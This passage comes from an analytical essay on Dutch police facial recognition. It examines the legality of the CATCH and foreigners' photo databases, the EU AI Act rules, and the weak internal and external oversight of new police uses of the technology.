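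Van Weel told parliament in a letter of 17 December 2025 that there is no legal basis for processing the biometric data of all foreigners in the separate database for criminal investigations (Ministerie van Asiel en Migratie, *Brief van de minister van Asiel en Migratie*, 2025). He conceded that copying everyone's photograph fails the tests of necessity and proportionality and breaches purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may be used for another only under strict conditions. This goes further than Houwing's claim that an explicit legal basis was missing.

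But Van Weel's concession covers only the copying. He maintained that Article 107 allows the government to give the police a foreigner's photograph in an individual case. He did not say that earlier searches had been unlawful or that investigators should disregard the matches, although all of those searches depended on the copied photographs. He also conceded nothing about the criminal database, which has a different legal basis.

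He gave practical reasons for continuing. The database had helped to identify unknown suspects of serious crimes in several investigations and had also identified victims, and the police had no other way to compare a face with those of foreigners. In a second memo, the Ministerie van Asiel en Migratie (2025) called the database very important in a few cases, such as those involving terrorism suspects. None of these documents gives the number of solved cases. The police search the database only a few times a year, so the government could reasonably say that the intrusion is small. But such rare use also makes it harder to justify holding millions of faces all year round, which was the part the law did not allow.

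Van Weel prefers to run the comparison inside the immigration register, with licensed software in a closed environment. The government would then no longer need a second database, and the police would receive data only in cases that meet the conditions. The bill was also meant to make those conditions binding for photographs, though the officials expected no change in practice, since the police already followed them.

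This would answer the objection to the copy but only partly answer the objection to the search, because software needs the biometric values of every face in the register to find one among millions. Van Weel left open whether the register would store these values permanently or calculate them for each search. Either way, each search would still compare the faces of people whom nobody suspects and who are in the register because they are not EU citizens. The Council of State's comparison with Dutch citizens would apply almost as much to the new arrangement as to the old one.

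In its advice of 22 January 2026, a parliamentary committee on fundamental rights wrote that searching inside the register "perhaps" fits existing law (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing*, 2026). It called the current processing unlawful and advised MPs to ask for a solution before the fourth quarter of 2026, when Van Weel expected to report the final outcome. It also wanted him to consider Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers. From June 2026, new rules would allow Eurodac to store facial images and widen its use for investigating serious crimes, which might make a national database less necessary.

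In May 2026 Vrij Nederland found that the database was still in use and still held eight million photographs. If the bill had not taken effect by 1 March, the government would have had to destroy all the photographs taken under the temporary power. Since so many remained, parliament seems to have passed the bill in time, though the government may instead have missed the deadline.

### Searches under the AI Act

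The EU's AI Act is stricter about live recognition than about CATCH. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from scanning faces live in public space, with exceptions that a member state must set out in its own law. After-the-fact identification remains legal but counts as high-risk. Struycken explained in his letter for the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid that suppliers of such systems must ensure they are accurate and check them for bias, while the organisations that use them must monitor them and provide human oversight. The police will also have to register their systems, in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public.

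Article 26 of the Act also requires each search to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and it bars the police from taking a decision that harms someone on the basis of the software's output alone. To search for a particular suspect or convict, the police need authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding. They do not need it for the first identification of a possible suspect, if that identification rests on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Most CATCH searches are first identifications, in which detectives have a picture from the scene and want a name. The Act will therefore probably not require a judge's permission for most searches of the criminal database, though the Netherlands is free to adopt stricter rules.

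Struycken gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Under the Act's transitional rules, public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. The Act is not meant to be a legal basis for processing personal data, so complying with it would not make up for the lack of one in Dutch law.

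## Is police facial recognition spreading, and who checks it?

In her 2020 essay, Houwing worried that a specific law setting out when the police may search by face could become the first step towards wider use. She wrote that a call for regulation is a call for a limited legal basis, and she did not expect the limits to last.

She saw two ways they could weaken. First, parliament can widen the law, or the government can stretch it by putting more people in the category it covers. Houwing pointed out that even with a power limited to fighting terrorism, the government decides who counts as a terrorist, and gave the example of non-violent groups on a British counter-terrorism list. Second, more agencies can get access to the data without any change in the law. She wrote that governments are keen to combine databases, often in the name of preventing fraud, and saw no reason why they would leave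 out faces. Her example was SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to detect fraud.

This is why she preferred a ban to rules that permit limited use. Her first choice, though, was for regulators to enforce European data protection law, which she thought already ruled out mass face surveillance. She thought enforcement would also strengthen the law for other cases. But she doubted that regulators would act, and feared a long period of trial and error over what the law allows, which an explicit ban would make clear.

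A ban can also weaken over time. The EU's ban on live recognition had exceptions from the start, and by 2024 the Dutch justice ministry was studying whether to use them. But a ban makes it harder for police to start using live recognition, because police without the cameras, software and watchlists need a public decision to get them. Once they have them, they can extend their use bit by bit.

### Live cameras and recorded footage

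Houwing's essay is about live cameras in public space, whereas CATCH searches recorded images. In a 2022 speech, Bits of Freedom argued that banning only live recognition would still allow at least the same harm, because the police can search stored footage to look into a person's past. They could find out how many other demonstrations an arrested protester had attended that month, or which other sources a journalist had met. Bits of Freedom also warned that allowing such searches would encourage the police and other camera owners to store more footage.

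The speaker added that "real-time" is vague, since a tennis match broadcast with a 50-second delay is still live to its viewers. The AI Act partly deals with this by counting short delays as real-time use, though it doesn't set a limit in seconds.

The argument about the past is stronger. With live recognition, the police must already be looking for someone when that person walks by, whereas an archive lets them choose their target later. But CATCH is used to put a name to an unknown face. The searches described in the speech start with a known person and find when and where they appeared, which requires software that searches the footage itself. The police could in theory send CATCH a still of every face at every demonstration, but about 2,000 requests a year, each checked by hand, is far too few for that.

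How far back the police could look also depends on how long they keep footage. Van Weel wrote in December 2024 that the police should delete demonstration footage they do not need as soon as possible, and within 28 days. That would rule out tracing a protester over several years, but not over the past month, as in the speech.

The limits on who the police may look for are less clear than they were at the launch, when Riemen told Security Management that an image had to show a suspect. In their figures for 2023, the Politie said more broadly that the person's identity must contribute substantially to preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Algorithm Register also includes unknown witnesses, while Van Weel again mentioned only suspects in answers to parliament in 2024. A journalist's source who witnessed a crime would be searchable under the register's description but not under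 Riemen's, though these differences may just be loose drafting.

### Protests

A dispute over whether the police use facial recognition on protesters began in October 2024, when the human rights organisation Amnesty International published a report on cameras at Dutch demonstrations. Its researchers had observed 24 protests and interviewed five organisers. One interviewee, who had organised protests against Covid measures, wondered whether the police were running their face through a database and could see that they had attended ten times before.

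Amnesty International's *Recording Dissent* does not confirm that fear. The police told the researchers that they do not use live recognition, although their camera cars carry Hikvision cameras with a face-capture function. Amnesty concluded that searching for faces afterwards is just as invasive as live recognition, and that any use of facial recognition to identify people amounts to mass surveillance. The police disagreed, and pointed out that there are many systems with different purposes. Amnesty's position goes too far for CATCH, because a search processes the faces of everyone in the database but does not record who attended a protest.

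Amnesty's most concrete case involves a different force, the military police (Royal Marechaussee), which used facial recognition to identify climate protesters at Schiphol Airport. It compared photographs from the protest with police systems and public sources, including social media. About 400 people were suspected of trespassing. In January 2024 prosecutors dropped all the cases, partly because a substantial part of the identification was wrong or impossible to verify. The case shows that police can use facial recognition on protesters over a fairly minor offence, and that the results can be unreliable. It is weaker evidence about CATCH, because Amnesty does not say that the Marechaussee used it, and CATCH does not search social media.

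In his reply to MPs on 9 December 2024, Van Weel wrote that the police do not use facial recognition to identify demonstrators, and search afterwards only when somebody has committed an offence (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kathmann, Lahlah en Mutluer*, 2024). He accepted that cameras may deter some people from protesting. His assurance does not cover demonstrators whom the police suspect of an offence. The threshold of four years' imprisonment that he mentioned applied to the people in the database, not to the person in the picture.

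Protesters can also end up in the database. The police told Amnesty that this can happen even for a lighter offence if a suspect refuses to identify themselves and the prosecution service orders a photograph.

The MPs asked how regularly the police use footage from bodycams and camera cars for facial recognition. Van Weel referred them to the total number of CATCH requests in 2023, which does not separate protests from other cases, so it is unclear how many protesters the police have searched for. Four days later, he rejected Amnesty's call for a complete ban in his formal reply, *Beleidsreactie rapport 'In beeld bij de politie'* (Directoraat-Generaal Politie en Veiligheidsregio's, 2024).

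### Old photographs and new tools

Houwing's essay does not mention the clearest Dutch example of function creep, the reuse of immigration photographs in the foreigners' database. This reuse gave the police the wider access to data that she warned about, but their use of it has not grown in the way she feared. Requiring a judge's permission has evidently kept searches rare, which supports regulation, but it did not stop the government from copying millions of faces.

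The police wrote their own rules for the newer tools, without any law being widened, a route Houwing had not described. In 2019 the minister, Grapperhaus, had told parliament that the police could not put facial recognition into operation without proper safeguards and a legal and ethical review. The police responded by setting up an internal group, the Community Gezichtsherkenning. According to *Inzetkader Gezichtsherkenningstechnologie Politie* (Buil, Knops and Zoetekouw, 2023), the group aimed to turn the minister's "no" into a reasoned "yes, provided" for well-defined cases. Provisional rules allowed limited experiments from the end of 2020, and the police leadership adopted the full deployment framework on 11 January 2023.

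Under the framework, anyone in the police who wants to use facial recognition in a new way has to write a plan and assess it on ten factors. Using the same set-up at a different time or place counts as a new use. The ten factors include the seriousness of the offence, whether it has already happened, whether the police know whom they are looking for, the location and duration, and the alternatives. A review committee with legal, ethical and technical experts then judges the plan. If the committee approves it, the Community discusses the plan, except in urgent cases, and the chief of police has to confirm the decision. A prosecutor or mayor can still refuse. Whoever carries out the plan has to report on the results.

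These rules are stricter than critics sometimes suggest. Buil and colleagues also require the police to fill and clean the reference database lawfully, and do not let them wait until the maximum retention period ends before deleting data. The criminal database would have had trouble meeting that condition, because the police kept photographs long after they should have deleted them. But the condition did not apply to it, because the framework covers only uses other than CATCH.

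Yeşilgöz-Zegerius sent the framework to the Tweede Kamer in February 2023 and announced a three-year trial with an evaluation. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Bart Custers discusses facial recognition on Nieuwsuur* (2024), she considered the framework enough to let the police experiment without specific legislation. Her officials had noted in a memo that it does not change the law (Directoraat-Generaal Politie en Veiligheidsregio's, 2023).

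By the end of 2023 the police had made six applications under the framework. They had approved at least one, for a tool called FaceF1nder, and two were still pending. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024), Yeşilgöz-Zegerius said the committee had approved FaceF1nder for a single case that might have been life-threatening. The Centre for Biometrics was still developing the tool. The MP Sneller had described it as software that recognises faces from databases, and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius did not explain how it differs from CATCH. A tool that compares a face with another set of photographs would modestly extend CATCH, but one that looks for a known face in hours of footage would bring the police much closer to the searches in Bits of Freedom's speech.

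In December 2024 Van Weel told the Tweede Kamer that the police were using only CATCH, that the Centre for Biometrics was running no experiments, and that the review committee knew of none. He did not say what had happened to the two pending applications. One known approval in nearly two years is slow growth, which suggests that either the framework restrained the police or there was little demand. But the ministry was exploring whether to permit live recognition in exceptional cases, which would be a much larger change than FaceF1nder.

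### Who judges the police's plans?

Houwing objected to the framework soon after its adoption. She and Maaike Zeeuw of Amnesty International signed their organisations' letter to MPs, *Input Bits of Freedom & Amnesty International voor het CD Politie* (12 April 2023). They complained that the police could set their own rules and then approve their own plans. They argued that the police can judge whether a tool is useful for their work, but parliament and the public should decide whether its use is in society's interest. They asked for safeguards and a legal basis, and wanted MPs to stop the experiments, demand more information and ban facial recognition that captures the faces of large numbers of people who are not suspected of anything.

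The letter mostly reconciles Houwing's call for a legal basis with her earlier warning about creating one. She and Zeeuw wrote that no law could justify mass surveillance, and in a footnote they left aside searches for individual suspects, without approving them. This suggests she wants a ban on scanning crowds and a law for whatever remains. The letter's main privacy argument therefore does not settle whether a CATCH search for a suspect is acceptable.

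Yeşilgöz-Zegerius defended the framework in March 2024. She told the Tweede Kamer that the police's ethics panel, which includes outside experts, had advised on it, and that the police had discussed it with prosecutors and regional mayors. She called the review committee independent because its members take no part in the investigation and have no interest in the outcome. This protects against a detective who badly wants to solve a case, but less against a police force that wants new technology, since the committee is part of the police. Outside experts helped with the rules, but individual plans do not need their approval.

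### The letter to the regulator

In January 2024 Houwing filed a freedom of information request to find out how the ordinary data protection checks had worked. She asked for the data protection impact assessments of the new uses, which are written risk analyses that the law requires before high-risk processing begins. She also asked for the advice on those uses from the data protection officer, the official inside the police who monitors compliance with privacy law.

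The police (Politie) replied in *Besluit op Woo-verzoek* (2024) that few such documents existed, and released some internal emails. In one, dated the day before the framework was adopted, an unnamed person, probably the data protection officer, wrote that they had heard about it in the corridors. They had assumed that the Dutch police did not use facial recognition at all, because parliament had been told so.

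In late February Henk Geveke, a senior police manager, asked whether an impact assessment was a bit redundant for a framework that already raised questions about proportionality. The reply was that the assessment should cover the actual use of data, and starting without one would be very risky. On 27 March the officer wrote that everyone now agreed on this, and that she had to warn Geveke that some uses might not have an assessment. The next day, more than a month after the minister had told parliament about the first approved use, she was still trying to find out who was responsible for it.

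Houwing sent the documents to the Data Protection Authority on 22 March 2024. She concluded that nobody had actively informed the officer or sought her advice, that the officer had to make enquiries herself, and that the police had made no impact assessment for the new uses. Houwing was worried about the officer's ability to supervise the police properly. She also criticised the minister for telling parliament only that there was a new use. The February 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer supports this criticism, since it mentioned one approval and did not describe the technology or the case.

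The emails strongly support her account of the officer's position. Her claim about the impact assessment is an inference from missing documents. The police said they had asked the officer, their internal data authority and the people who wrote the framework for documents, but did not mention asking the team behind the application, which might have had its own assessment. Still, the police could easily have said so if one existed.

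Instead, they answered that an impact assessment is a separate duty from the framework's review, and that not every individual use requires one or has to go to the officer. This defence is odd because the framework makes compliance with the rules on impact assessments a condition for approval. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius told parliament the same five days after the Politie answered Houwing. If nobody had made an assessment for a use that needed one, the committee had approved a plan that broke the police's own rules.

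The officer added that she faces no obstacles to raising concerns internally and can report possible violations in her public annual report. But her freedom to object is of limited use if she learns of a new tool only after it has been approved, and she does not make the final decision.

Houwing asked the Authority to protect people's privacy against the practice, and to investigate the position of internal oversight and strengthen it where necessary. In April the Authority asked the ministry about the legal basis, but not about the data protection officer. It is unclear whether the Authority took up that part of her letter.

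### Checks from outside

The police also point out that criminal courts can review how they obtained their evidence. Houwing answered in her letter that many cases never reach a judge. This is a good reply, because the people who most need protection are often those with no case against them. Someone detectives question after a false match and then rule out will not appear in court, and neither will the thousands of others whose faces the software compared. Prosecutors can also catch mistakes, as they did after the Schiphol protest, but only after the identification.

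Before a search, the amount of outside control depends on the database and the tool. Van Weel described the arrangements in December 2024:

| Use | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Search of the criminal database | The investigating officer, who checks the legal basis |
| Search of the foreigners' database | An investigating judge, at a prosecutor's request |
| New use of facial recognition | The police review committee and the chief of police |

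The strictest check therefore applies to a search the police rarely make. They search the criminal database far more often, and those searches need no outside approval.

The Data Protection Authority can intervene in all of these uses. According to Amnesty International (2024), it set up a special team on facial recognition in 2023, and the team began with a legal framework and visits to researchers. In 2022, the authority had fined the police for using camera cars without a risk assessment. The fine shows that it is willing to act, but fines can be slow to work. Two years later, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD)* (2024), Van Weel reported that the police had only recently completed an impact assessment for their camera vehicles.

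He nevertheless considered the Authority well enough equipped. When MPs asked him to check with the regulators that they always receive the documents they need, he answered that they do, relying on what the police had told him. He also rejected Amnesty's proposal for a mandatory human rights assessment before the police introduce new technology, arguing that impact assessments already cover risks such as discrimination. The police have not reliably made those assessments in time, which weakens his argument.

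According to the Algorithm Register, the police have prepared an impact assessment for CATCH, but the entry gives neither its date nor its findings, so outsiders cannot judge from it how the police weighed the risks. The government also sent parliament a privacy audit of the national police in December 2024 (Tweede Kamer, 2024), but it is unclear whether the auditors examined CATCH.
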